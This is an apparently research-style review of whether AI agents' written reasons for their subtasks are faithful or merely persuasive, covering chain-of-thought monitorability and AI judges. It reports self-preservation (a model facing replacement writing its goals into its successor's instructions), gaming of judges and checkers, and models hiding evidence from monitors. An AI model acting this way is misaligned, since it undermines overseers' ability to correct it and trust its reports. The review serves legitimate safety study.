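It is hard to say why a large model ignores its own reasoning, since its training data is vast and mixed. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, built a case small enough to control. They trained tiny models on arithmetic with the numbers 0 to 96, which wrap around like the hours on a clock. Each example has a problem, one written step and an answer:

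2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

A model could learn to get the answer from the written step, by computing 18 − 19, or straight from the problem, by computing 2 × 9 − 19. Either way, the result is −1, which wraps around to 96. On clean examples, the two methods produce identical text, so nobody could tell them apart by reading. The researchers told them apart by replacing the 18 with a random number. If the model works from the step, its answer changes to match, but if it works from the problem, it ignores the step and still answers 96.

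They then corrupted some of the training data by putting random numbers into the written steps while leaving the answers correct. If 30% of the steps are wrong, a model that relies on them will be wrong nearly 30% of the time, so it does better by working from the original problem. The models relied on the written steps when there was little noise, but quickly switched to skipping them above a critical level.

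A threshold is slightly surprising, because even a little noise gives some advantage to skipping the step. Wang and colleagues explain it by a preference for simple rules. Working from the step takes one operation and working from the problem takes two, and training favours the simpler rule as long as it is about as accurate. When they tested this with problems that took three operations instead of two, the models became less likely to skip the step.

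Three-layer models doing clock arithmetic are much simpler than an orchestrator. But the mechanism needs only training text in which the stated reason poorly predicts the outcome, and business plans surely contain a lot of that. A project proposal often gives a reason that would have suited several other projects equally well, or that someone added only because the form asked for one. Letting its reasons determine its tasks would do little to help a model predict such documents.

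Some training data is post-hoc by construction. Developers often have questions with good answers but no reasoning to go with them, so they show a model both and ask it to write the steps in between. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much the visible answer affects the reasoning in this arrangement. One measure counts how many of the answer's distinctive words turn up in the reasoning. Another calculates how much easier the answer is to predict for someone who has read the reasoning. The most revealing one tracks the process of writing:

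A = average over tokens of [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)].

Here H is entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty. If A is large, showing the model the answer makes it much more certain of what to write next throughout the text.

Peng and colleagues found that telling a model to reason step by step without revealing the answer until the end removes some of the telltale words but increases A. They attribute this to the model having to keep track of an answer in order to avoid it, much as people who try not to think of something end up thinking of it. When they instead had the model first outline the types of step, such as planning, recalling a fact or drawing an inference, and then fill in the outline, all three measures fell. Models trained on the resulting text scored up to 10 points higher on benchmarks than models trained with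 the "don't reveal it" instruction.

An orchestrator that writes a link beneath a subtask is in the same position as these models, because the subtask it has to justify is already written. Telling it to justify each subtask as though it had not yet chosen may therefore only make it harder to tell that the links were written afterward. Peng and colleagues also warn that models trained on such reasoning learn its linear, confident style and don't explore alternatives. All four links in the support-desk table are written this way.

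### Where the written steps do the work

However, some problems are too hard for a model to solve before it starts writing, so the text has to do part of the computation. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues chose three types of puzzle, including working out dates on a calendar, on which a small Qwen model scores below 20% without written reasoning and above 90% with it. The model therefore gets at least 70 of every 100 puzzles right only when it writes out its reasoning, and on those it could not have been rationalizing an answer it already had.

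They propose a score for this, which they call Necessity. If p is the probability that the model gives its answer after its reasoning, and p₀ is the probability that it gives the same answer with no reasoning, then

Necessity = (log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀).

With p = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.1, the score is 0.91, and the answer depends mostly on the reasoning. With p = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.88, the score is 0.10, and the model would nearly always have given the same answer without writing anything. A high score doesn't show that the written reasoning describes how the model reached its answer, because the model can compute something else while writing. So the researchers also test whether reasoning from an unrelated puzzle, cut to the same length, works as well.

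The other experiments fit this reply. Cox and colleagues found answers hardest to predict in logical deduction, and Wang and colleagues' models still relied on the written step when problems were harder. The reply also has practical support. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that watching a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs, and that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor.

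Correct answers are not a reliable sign of faithful reasoning, however. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) found only weak or inconsistent associations between unfaithfulness and correctness on math problems and multi-step questions. Unfaithfulness was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer. This is slightly at odds with the idea that models rationalize when they are confident, but the studies measure different things. Liu, Zhang and Lei look for reliance on earlier text that the logic of the steps doesn't explain.

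### Newer models need less written reasoning

If written steps are informative because a model can't manage without them, they should become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines this using two stand-ins for monitorability, or how well an observer can identify something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. The stand-ins are how much the model can do without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains.

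In pretraining, a model learns to predict ordinary text. The better it predicts text (the lower its perplexity), the more it can do without written reasoning. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a December 2026 post by draganover, contains further evidence of the link with perplexity. In it, draganover asks every leading developer to publish its figures.

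Successive OpenAI models have become much better at altering their written reasoning when told to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports results from more than 13,000 tasks in which models had to alter their reasoning in a specified way. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. The Stack, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that Astra also tends to write shorter reasoning that omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and sometimes writes no reasoning at all. OpenAI links this to the model's ability to do tasks without first putting them into words, and is confident that changes to Astra's architecture did not cause it.

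Most of the evidence on Astra comes from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what the model can do rather than what it normally does. The decline in monitorability also isn't inevitable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes additional training that largely restored monitorability in models that had lost it and improved it in models that hadn't. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning can also make reasoning easier to monitor, depending on the training data. But developers would have to choose to do this, whereas they pursue better text prediction anyway.

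OpenAI has seen no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside unrelated text, so it thinks the risk of evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

### From answers to subtask links

Writing a link is a task of that kind. The link for a larger compute budget (d) needed no facts about this company's tickets. The orchestrator could write an equally fluent link for a subtask that someone else had picked at random.

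Choosing the subtasks well is much harder, because the orchestrator has to find out where the 20 hours go, estimate what each change would save and notice where two changes overlap. If it works this out in its chain of thought, that text is probably part of the computation, and the argument from hard puzzles applies to it. The argument doesn't apply to the sentence the orchestrator later writes in the "reason" field. The reasoning is finished by then, so the sentence can report it, simplify it or replace it with something that sounds better.

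It seems likely, then, that one-sentence links are post-hoc more often than the reasoning that models write on hard problems. This is an inference, because none of the experiments tested a subtask link. Most used questions with a correct answer, often multiple-choice. An orchestrator chooses from an open-ended set, and it may have no firm leaning when it starts to plan. If so, its written reasoning could affect the choice more than it could in the questions about anachronisms. However, training could make post-hoc links more common if it rewards links that readers like.

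The inference is weakest for links that take some work to write. Suppose the rule requires the orchestrator to state how many hours (a) will save. To get that figure right, it can't rely on fluency alone and has to look up how many tickets change teams and how long each transfer takes, then do the arithmetic. But it can do all of this after it has settled on (a). Suppose the records show that routing saves 20 minutes rather than 4 hours. The number in the link would be accurate, and what matters is whether the orchestrator would then take (a) out of the plan.

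## When the written reason changes what the agent does

If the orchestrator found that routing saves only 20 minutes and kept the routing subtask (a) anyway, its link would be accurate but have no effect. The claim that links have effects can mean either that changing the text changes the next action, or that requiring a link to the objective improves the choice. The first can be true without the second, because an agent that acts on whatever it has just written will follow bad reasons as readily as good ones.

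### Swapping the reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested the first claim on an agent that manages a few files. The agent has to move each of three log files to an archive if it is unlocked and leave it alone if it is locked. It sees the state of every lock at the start. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and reports which file, but not whether it is now locked, so the agent has to work that out from the history.

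The models broke the rule much less often when they wrote out their reasoning before each command. When Qwen3-8B, a small open model, tried to move or delete a file, it broke the rule 22.8% of the time without written reasoning and at most 2.3% of the time with it. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2% and at most 4.8%.

The researchers then prepared pairs of histories that were identical except that a log file was locked in one and unlocked in the other. Each model wrote reasoning for both, and the researchers gave it the locked history with the reasoning from the unlocked one. Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104. Neither model ever moved it when given the reasoning it had written for the locked history. When the researchers kept the reasoning the same and changed the history, the outcome changed in at most two pairs. When the file's lock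 had changed since the start, Qwen3-8B still followed the reasoning from the other history, but Qwen3.5-9B mostly didn't.

It also matters which part of the reasoning changes. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about locks, the agent's move changed in just one pair. Giving Qwen3-8B a correct table of every lock immediately before the command reduced violations from 49% of attempts to 32%, compared with 6% when it used its own reasoning. The action seems to depend more on what the reasoning concludes the agent should do than on the facts it mentions. This is a problem for links, which consist mostly of supporting facts. Changing "tickets lose hours in transfers" to "tickets lose minutes in transfers" might not stop an orchestrator from routing tickets by topic if it has already written that it will.

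In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 400 decisions from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For each decision, the model had to choose between an expert's action and a worse one. In one condition, the researchers inserted a plausible argument for the worse action as though the model had written it, and let the model complete only the final choice. They tested both the original model and a version they had trained to compare actions.

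| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct with no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct after a wrong reason | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Followed the wrong reason | 81.75% | 28.25% |

The original model's own reasoning didn't make it more accurate, yet an inserted reason almost decided its choice. Training rewarded the model for picking the expert's action, whatever its reasoning said. After training, its reasoning raised its accuracy by 5.75 percentage points, and it was much better at resisting bad arguments. It still followed more than a quarter of them, which is a concern if a sub-agent receives its instructions with a persuasive justification attached.

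### When contradicting the reasoning changes nothing

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) had a GPT-4o agent answer questions, replaced the first step of its reasoning with a contradictory one, and let it continue from there. The answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but for only 20% of mathematics questions. These figures are only a rough guide, because the paper mentions both 500 questions and 30 audited pieces of reasoning, and rates of 92% and 96% could not both come from 30 cases.

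In one case, the first step was altered to deny that humans cause global warming, and the agent gave almost exactly its original answer. Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning is a "narrative veneer" over a decision made elsewhere. But the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it, and an agent that rejects a false premise in writing and then answers correctly may well be using its reasoning. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) makes the related point that, in tests of this kind, a model may treat an edited step that conflicts with the original question as an inconsistency in the prompt rather than as something to act on.

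Two differences between the experiments probably explain most of the disagreement. First, the model can get the answer without the text in some experiments but not in others. GPT-4o learned about global warming in training, but no model could have learned in training whether a particular log file is locked. Arithmetic falls in between, which fits the lower figure for mathematics. Second, the experiments gave the model different chances to recover from the altered text. Khanzadeh changed one early step and let the agent write the rest, whereas the file experiment replaced the whole argument, including its conclusion, and left the agent to write only the command.

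An orchestrator's subtasks vary in the same way. Routing tickets by topic is such a common idea that a model might propose it regardless of what it has written about transfers. A subtask based on this company's records, such as moving two people to the night shift because most slow tickets arrive after 10 p.m., should depend much more on what the orchestrator has written about those records.

### Plans that agents declare but don't follow

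The distance between the text and the action matters too. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a plan and then carry it out one step at a time. The agents could see the plan, but nothing forced them to follow it. The researchers tested three models on household tasks, two sets of web tasks and software repairs. On the household tasks, the repairs and one set of web tasks, the agents completed the planned steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the task. On the other set of web tasks, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs.

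On household tasks, agents followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. These figures come from an automatic check that agreed only modestly with two human reviewers, about as much as the reviewers agreed with each other. Leaving a plan isn't always a mistake, since an agent may discover something that makes the next step pointless.

Still, having the plan in view raised success only slightly. DeepSeek-V4 completed 44% of household tasks without a plan and 48% with one. When software controlled the order of work according to the type of plan, success rose to between 56% and 92%. The highest figure came from trying several plans and keeping the best result, so some of the gain reflects extra attempts. The quality of the written plan predicted success poorly. When Oota and colleagues had another model grade the plans, the correlation between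 grade and success on household tasks never exceeded 0.18.

The file experiment helps explain why an early plan has so little effect. Reasoning at the moment of action reduced Qwen3-8B's violations by 20.9 percentage points, while keeping earlier reasoning in view reduced them by only another 0.5. Old notes could also do harm. In 75 cases, the background job locked a file after the agent's last note had correctly described it as unlocked. An agent that kept its notes but did no new reasoning moved the locked file 31 times, compared with 10 for an agent without the notes.

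A link can go out of date in the same way. If the company merges its support teams, transfers may stop causing delays, but the link for (a) will still list them as the cause. The orchestrator could reconsider the link just before it delegates the subtask. Alternatively, software could turn the reason into a condition and run (a) only while transfers take up more than an hour of the average reply time.

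Errors in old text can also spread. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents store their reasoning and reuse it, whereas a model answering a single question can discard it. A link written after one choice can therefore influence the next. If the orchestrator invents the claim that transfers take up 5 hours to justify (a), it may later plan staff training around that figure.

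### Misaligned actions usually come with reasons

An agent can give a reason for a harmful action as easily as for a good one. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed ten models in 35 simulated workplaces in fields such as finance, healthcare and software. While doing routine tasks, each agent discovered a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an improper way to counter it. The rate of misaligned behaviour ranged from 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 62.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

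The sample instructions for an office assistant already require the agent to explain its evidence, its assumptions and "why each action follows from your directive", which is close to the stricter rule for links. Such an instruction evidently isn't enough to prevent misaligned actions. It may have prevented some, but the benchmark has no comparison without it to show whether it did.

Another model, GPT-5 mini, judged whether each response gave a reason for taking or not taking the improper option. Pooling the ten models, 98.5% of misaligned responses gave a reason, and so did 95.3% of compliant ones. A check that accepted any action with a stated reason would therefore have a discrimination of

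D = 95.3 / 98.5 ≈ 0.97,

which is very slightly worse than no check at all. The judge sometimes mistook a factual summary for a justification, so the true percentages may be somewhat lower.

The content of the reasons is more informative. About 70% of compliant responses acknowledged that taking the improper option would be wrong. Among misaligned responses, 48% acknowledged this and took the option anyway.

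Two of the software examples show that an agent can plausibly link both acceptable and unacceptable actions to a broad directive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to mark failed tests as passed, citing its directive to maintain high-quality engineering judgment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was about to be replaced by another agent, wrote its own goals into storage that its successor would load as instructions. It described this as the most direct way to uphold its primary directive.

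Nor does a stated reason show what drove the action. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, describe a customer who asks about a late delivery and receives a refund. The agent had a stored memory of earlier refunds earning high scores, and this memory, rather than the customer's question, led to the refund. Their method reveals the agent's history one piece at a time and measures how much each piece raises the probability of the action it finally took:

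gain = log p(action | history including this piece) − log p(action | history before it).

If a link written before the subtask raised the subtask's probability from 5% to 60%, the gain would be 2.5. A rise from 60% to 63% would give a gain of 0.05. Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight constructed cases, so its reliability on long, messy projects is unknown.

### Whether demanding a link improves the choice

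No published experiment appears to have compared the same orchestrator with and without a rule that every subtask must link to the top-level objective. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) does tell an agent to explain which unfinished requirement its next action addresses. But the same system also replays the plan in software before accepting the action, so any benefit could come from the replay rather than the explanation.

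The closest test is in *OverAct* (2026), which studies agents that use more tools than the user's request calls for. Its method, SelfAudit, makes the agent tie each planned action to specific words in the request before acting, which reduced excess tool use by 28%. In a pilot of 50 episodes, the reduction was only 18% when the researchers reworded the tool descriptions so that they no longer resembled typical requests. The agent may have been matching words to some extent, rather than judging what the user needed. An orchestrator could also match words by putting "faster replies" into every link.

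The researchers also tested a version that kept only the justification. It made three of the four models worse on a measure of privacy exposure, by 8%, 19% and 22%, and improved the fourth by 2%. The effect was largest in the models that were already most inclined to rationalize wide tool use. One possible explanation, combining the two findings above, is that a model can easily write a reason for a tool call, and the written reason then makes the call more likely. If orchestrators behave this way, a rule that requires only a justification could increase the number of subtasks like copying the customer database (c).

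*Agentic Critical Training* contains another partial test. It compares basic prompts with and without an instruction to think step by step about which action "best advances the task" before choosing. With the instruction, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 32.6% to 50.0% in ALFWorld but fell from 18.2% to 15.5% in a simulated online shop. A second model, Olmo 3, improved on every benchmark. The instruction seems to help more often than not, but since the model doesn't think first at all without it, the benefit may come from thinking before acting, whether or not the thinking concerns the objective.

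Asking an agent to reconsider doesn't reliably help. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), agents handled simulated airline requests, and a gate could send back any action that would change a record. Success was measured as the share of tasks that an agent completed in all three attempts. Sending back every such action once, without judging it, raised GPT-4.1's success only from 26% to 28%, while the full gate, which judged each action, raised it to 40%. But for another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending actions back at random worked as well as the full gate, raising success from 32% to 42%. Some agents seem to improve with any chance to reconsider, while others also need a signal that something is wrong.

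### Asking before or after the choice

Psychologists have long studied how a similar rule affects people. They call it accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's beliefs or actions to someone else. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. It works best when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know and who cares about how they decided. People who learn they are accountable only after forming an opinion tend to defend what they already think.

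A 1983 experiment by Tetlock tested whether it matters when people learn that they will have to justify a judgment. People read evidence from a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to the evidence they had read first. This bias disappeared when people knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but remained when they found out after reading and before giving the verdict. The people told late had not yet publicly committed to anything, but the warning came too late to change how they had read the evidence.

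It also matters whether the reason is written before or after the decision. Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger (1989) asked people to list their thoughts on political issues either before or after stating their positions. People who expected to justify themselves and had already stated a position listed more defensive and one-sided thoughts.

Early accountability has drawbacks as well. Tetlock and Boettger found, also in 1989, that accountable people predicting students' grades paid more attention to irrelevant details, presumably because they were trying to consider everything. An orchestrator under a similar rule might mention every file it has read. Later work has raised doubts about judging people only on how they decide. Welton Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, followed more than a thousand forecasters for ten months.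 Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others, and those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for their reasoning process. This favours measuring whether a subtask worked in addition to reading the reason for it.

A person may think harder to avoid embarrassment, but an orchestrator may have no equivalent motive. Even so, a reason can influence an orchestrator's subtask only if it is written first. *GPTNT* (2026), a benchmark in which agents cooperate to defuse bombs in a video game, therefore makes models finish their reasoning before they give an action.

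Even a reason written before the subtask may come too late to influence the choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked agents' preferences during reasoning and found that agents switched six times on average before settling. The median point of commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. Before that point, 68% of the agents' sentences interpreted the situation, compared with 29% afterwards. *Why2Speak* (2026) offers similar evidence. The model's internal activity showed much more sign of its eventual explanation at the end of the reasoning than before the reasoning began, which suggests that the model constructs the explanation as it reasons.

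A rule that reaches the orchestrator early has a fair chance of changing its choice, because the choice often isn't fixed when the orchestrator starts thinking. But if the orchestrator finishes thinking before it fills in a form, asking for the link before the subtask on that form comes too late to affect the choice.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) lists several moments at which an agent could explain itself, including during planning, after planning but before execution, and after each action. A justification given after planning lets a manager block the database copy before it happens, but it comes too late to influence the orchestrator's decision to propose it. To influence that decision, the rule would have to apply during planning. The orchestrator might have to state where the 20 hours go, list several possible subtasks with the hours each would save, and only then choose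 one. An export of ticket times and topics might then appear beside (c) while both were still options.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would give the same orchestrator the same objectives, files and thinking budget under different versions of the rule. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) uses part of this design, comparing prompts that differ only in whether the model thinks and then acts or decides and then explains. An experiment on links should also vary when the orchestrator learns of the rule, since the human studies suggest that the timing matters separately from the order of writing.

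| Version | When the orchestrator learns of the rule | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Never | Subtasks only |
| Early rule, link first | Before planning | A link, then the subtask |
| Early rule, link second | Before planning | The subtask, then a link |
| Late rule | After a draft plan, which it may revise | A link for each subtask |
| Sham rule | Before planning | A sentence of similar length that restates the subtask |

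The sham rule, a kind of control that *OverAct* also uses, would separate the effect of the link from the effect of writing an extra sentence. The files should contain temptations whose value the researchers know, such as a brochure recommending the outside analytics service in (c), along with useful subtasks that are easy to miss. Nobody should review the links during the experiment, because a reviewer's rejections would hide whether the rule changed the orchestrator's own choices.

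Researchers would mainly compare the share of bad subtasks in each set of plans. They would also need to count the useful subtasks, because an orchestrator could avoid bad ones by proposing fewer subtasks overall. If 20% of plans contained a bad subtask without the rule, detecting a fall to 15% with the usual statistical standards would take about 900 plans for each version, and more if many of them shared the same scenario. This is feasible, since Zhang and colleagues collected 875 responses from each of their ten models.

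## How seeking approval shapes justifications and their readers

The experiment just described had no reviewers, but a company that asks for links will usually have someone read them. Suppose a checker, human or AI, reviews the links, and the orchestrator earns a reward for accepted links and rewrites rejected ones. Its links will then become more like the ones the checker accepts. This does no harm if the checker accepts links only for subtasks that serve the objective, but if it also accepts well-written links for bad subtasks, the orchestrator will get better at writing those.

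### Rewriting a link until it passes

The drift can happen within a single run, without any change to the model. Suppose the checker rejects the link for copying the customer database (c). The orchestrator might replace the subtask with a small export of ticket times and topics, which is the kind of change the rejection is meant to produce. Or it might keep the subtask and write a more convincing justification for it. *COBALT* (2026), a study of models that write code, describes a similar problem as "in-context reward hacking", in which a model exploits faulty feedback without any change to its parameters.

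Take the stricter check from earlier, which accepts 98% of good subtasks and 20% of bad ones. Suppose the orchestrator never changes a rejected subtask and only rewrites its link, and each new version has the same independent chance of passing. After k attempts, a bad subtask has passed with probability 1 − 0.8ᵏ. If 100 of 1,000 subtasks are bad, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Bad subtasks accepted | Discrimination | Bad share of accepted subtasks |
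|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.9 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 49% | 2.0 | 5.1% |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 | 9.0% |

Allowing ten attempts makes the strict check about as useless as the lenient one, but the number of attempts is informative. Bad subtasks account for 2% of the links that pass on the first attempt, 48% of those that pass on the second, and 97% of those that pass on the third, because by then almost all the good subtasks have passed. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes a similar pattern in models that keep generating answers until one satisfies an imperfect verifier.

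Checking the same link several times has the opposite effect. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that a majority vote over N independent checks of one submission is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18), if a single check is reliable by a fixed margin. With 51 checks, that bound is about 6%. The proof doesn't cover drawing a new submission for each check, which gives another chance for one to pass by luck.

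Real attempts are less independent than the table assumes. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, had a language model review 984 research papers and revise them over ten rounds in response to its own reviews. Revision could raise the overall score of only 36% of the papers. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), however, found that revision guided by an AI judge consistently improved responses. But with links, the subtask often needs improving rather than the sentence. It might be sensible to require a resubmitted link to come with either a changed subtask or a new fact, such as the number of hours tickets spend in transfers.

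It is less clear whether the checker should be told that it is reading a second attempt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt included an attempt number and a randomly chosen low earlier score. Seven of the models scored the same texts lower in that condition, GPT-4.1 by 0.41 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.71. The arithmetic above justifies some suspicion of later attempts, but these texts lost points even though they were of moderate to good quality. Recording the number of attempts for the managers may be safer than showing it to the checker.

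### Training on the checker's verdicts

If a developer rewards approved links during training, what the model learns persists in its parameters. The model can then write links of the approved kind on its first attempt, and counting attempts no longer reveals anything.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, observed a close equivalent. They trained small models to answer science questions, with rewards from an AI judge that scored answers against a list of criteria. One version had first learned to imitate answers written by a larger model that could see the criteria. After 600 steps of reward training, 75.2% of this version's answers contained phrases that referred to the criteria or vouched for the answer's correctness, structure or length. When asked to derive a physics formula, it wrote that the formula "is derived" and that the response met the criteria, and the judge gave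 it full marks.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the suspicious answers and told it not to give credit for such claims. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A second version went through the same loop after first learning to match the larger model's word-by-word probabilities on its own drafts. Only 1.7% of its answers contained such phrases, and regrading barely changed its score.

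A link is a claim to have met a criterion, so this habit can easily appear there. The sentence "This subtask directly advances the top-level objective" would fit any of the four subtasks in the support-desk table. Telling the checker to ignore such sentences is easy and would probably remove the crudest cases. It wouldn't remove a link like the one for (c), which gives a specific reason without mentioning the rule.

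### Reasoning towards a favoured conclusion

A model may learn to argue for bad choices even if nobody rewards the argument. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied this as motivated reasoning, psychology's term for reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours by stressing support and playing down objections.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, in five separate settings. The first rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. Two others offered a choice between a safe option and a risky one, and rewarded the model for recommending the safe option in one setting and the risky option in the other. The last two did the same with a smaller payoff now and a larger one later. The model wrote its reasoning before each answer. In each of ten rounds, it produced 16 responses to every prompt, and the highest-scoring responses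 became examples to prefer and the lowest-scoring ones examples to avoid. The scoring rewarded the trained behaviour and penalised bad formatting, but did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning.

Howe and Carroll then gave the trained models written principles that required the opposite behaviour. A model trained to prefer quick payoffs, for example, had to favour long-term benefit. Over the ten rounds, the models followed the principles less and less, and motivated reasoning increased in all five settings. The decline in fully genuine reasoning closely tracked the decline in obedience. One model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that the anger it caused would raise awareness and lead to social change.

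The main version of the test made rationalization easy in the four settings with choices, because the prompt asked the model which option it thought was right before it worked through the principles. In another version, the prompt simply told the models to follow the principles. Obedience was higher on average, but motivated reasoning still usually grew with training, though less smoothly.

To measure motivated reasoning, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each piece of reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of the researchers rated 50 examples from the eighth round of one setting on the same scale. The two sets of ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. In one case, one rating was 1 and the other was 5. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance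 and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80 or 0.86 depending on where they divided the scale. That is good agreement, but it comes from one human rater and one setting.

They also tested how the reasoning affected a reader. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct, without the extra training, checked whether each answer followed the principles, first with only the principles and the final answer, and then with the reasoning as well. In some cases, it correctly flagged a violation when given the answer alone but approved the same answer when the reasoning was included. These cases became more common during training in all five settings. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the checker, the reasoning misled it in only 0 to 2 of about 60 cases at every stage of training. The count includes only cases where the reasoning misled the checker into missing a violation, not any where it helped the checker catch one.

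### Why a faithful reason can still mislead

Motivated reasoning isn't necessarily unfaithful. It may be an accurate record of a process that was itself bent towards a conclusion.

Suppose an orchestrator's training rewarded it for emptying ticket queues. Given the support-desk objective, it considers closing silent tickets (b). It reasons that customers who have been quiet for a day have probably solved their own problems, that a shorter queue helps everyone else, and that anyone still waiting can write in again. If this reasoning led to the choice, a link is faithful when it reports that reasoning, even though the orchestrator has played down the harm to customers who are still waiting for a reply.

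A model's activations can sometimes reveal bias better than its written reasoning. *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) looked for motivated reasoning in models that had switched to a hinted answer and argued for it without mentioning the hint. A simple classifier that used activations from before the model wrote anything detected these cases as well as an AI monitor that read the whole chain of thought. A classifier applied after the reasoning did better than the monitor. Both classifiers need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its orchestrator usually doesn't have.

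Howe and Carroll's results come from one small model and one training run per setting, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary. They also created the conflict deliberately, and every training example went against the principles introduced later. They doubt that a leading developer would train on such data and leave open what would happen if only 5% of examples were bad. Their model could also make its choices without written reasoning, whereas good planning may require it. An orchestrator's conflicts would probably be milder, such as a trained habit of finishing quickly against an instruction to protect customer satisfaction. However, nobody rewarded Howe and Carroll's models for convincing the checker, and a company that trains its orchestrator on accepted links would add that pressure.

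### How a reason changes the verdict

A reason can also sway its reader when it comes from a model without a trained bias. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that AI judges of agents' work give more favourable verdicts when only the accompanying reasoning changes. Ordinary explanations can have a similar effect. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation and 29.7% when they saw a plain justification.

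They also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. The justification had made them more willing to accept both correct and incorrect answers, without clearly changing how well they could tell the two apart. One measure of discrimination, the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the rate for incorrect ones, fell from 76.7 / 57.6 ≈ 1.33 to 87.4 / 70.3 ≈ 1.24.

Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques worked no better than plain justifications, so an orchestrator doesn't need to be manipulative to have this effect. Generic text with no specific support for the answer made the judges slightly stricter, so a rule that requires links to be specific may make them more persuasive for good and bad subtasks alike.

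The effect depends heavily on the reader. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge answers to 500 factual questions, with and without seeing the reasoning behind them. The answers came from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and only 23.2% were right. The table converts the published results into acceptance rates.

| Judge | Right answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Discrimination, without → with reasoning |
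|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% → 96% | 50% → 86% | 1.7 → 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 89% → 83% | 30% → 29% | 2.9 → 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% → 75% | 45% → 23% | 2.0 → 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% → 56% | 29% → 8% | 3.2 → 7.4 |

The reasoning made the small judge's approval almost useless as evidence that an answer was right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found errors in the reasoning and became much more discriminating, but it also rejected nearly half of the right answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge became more lenient.

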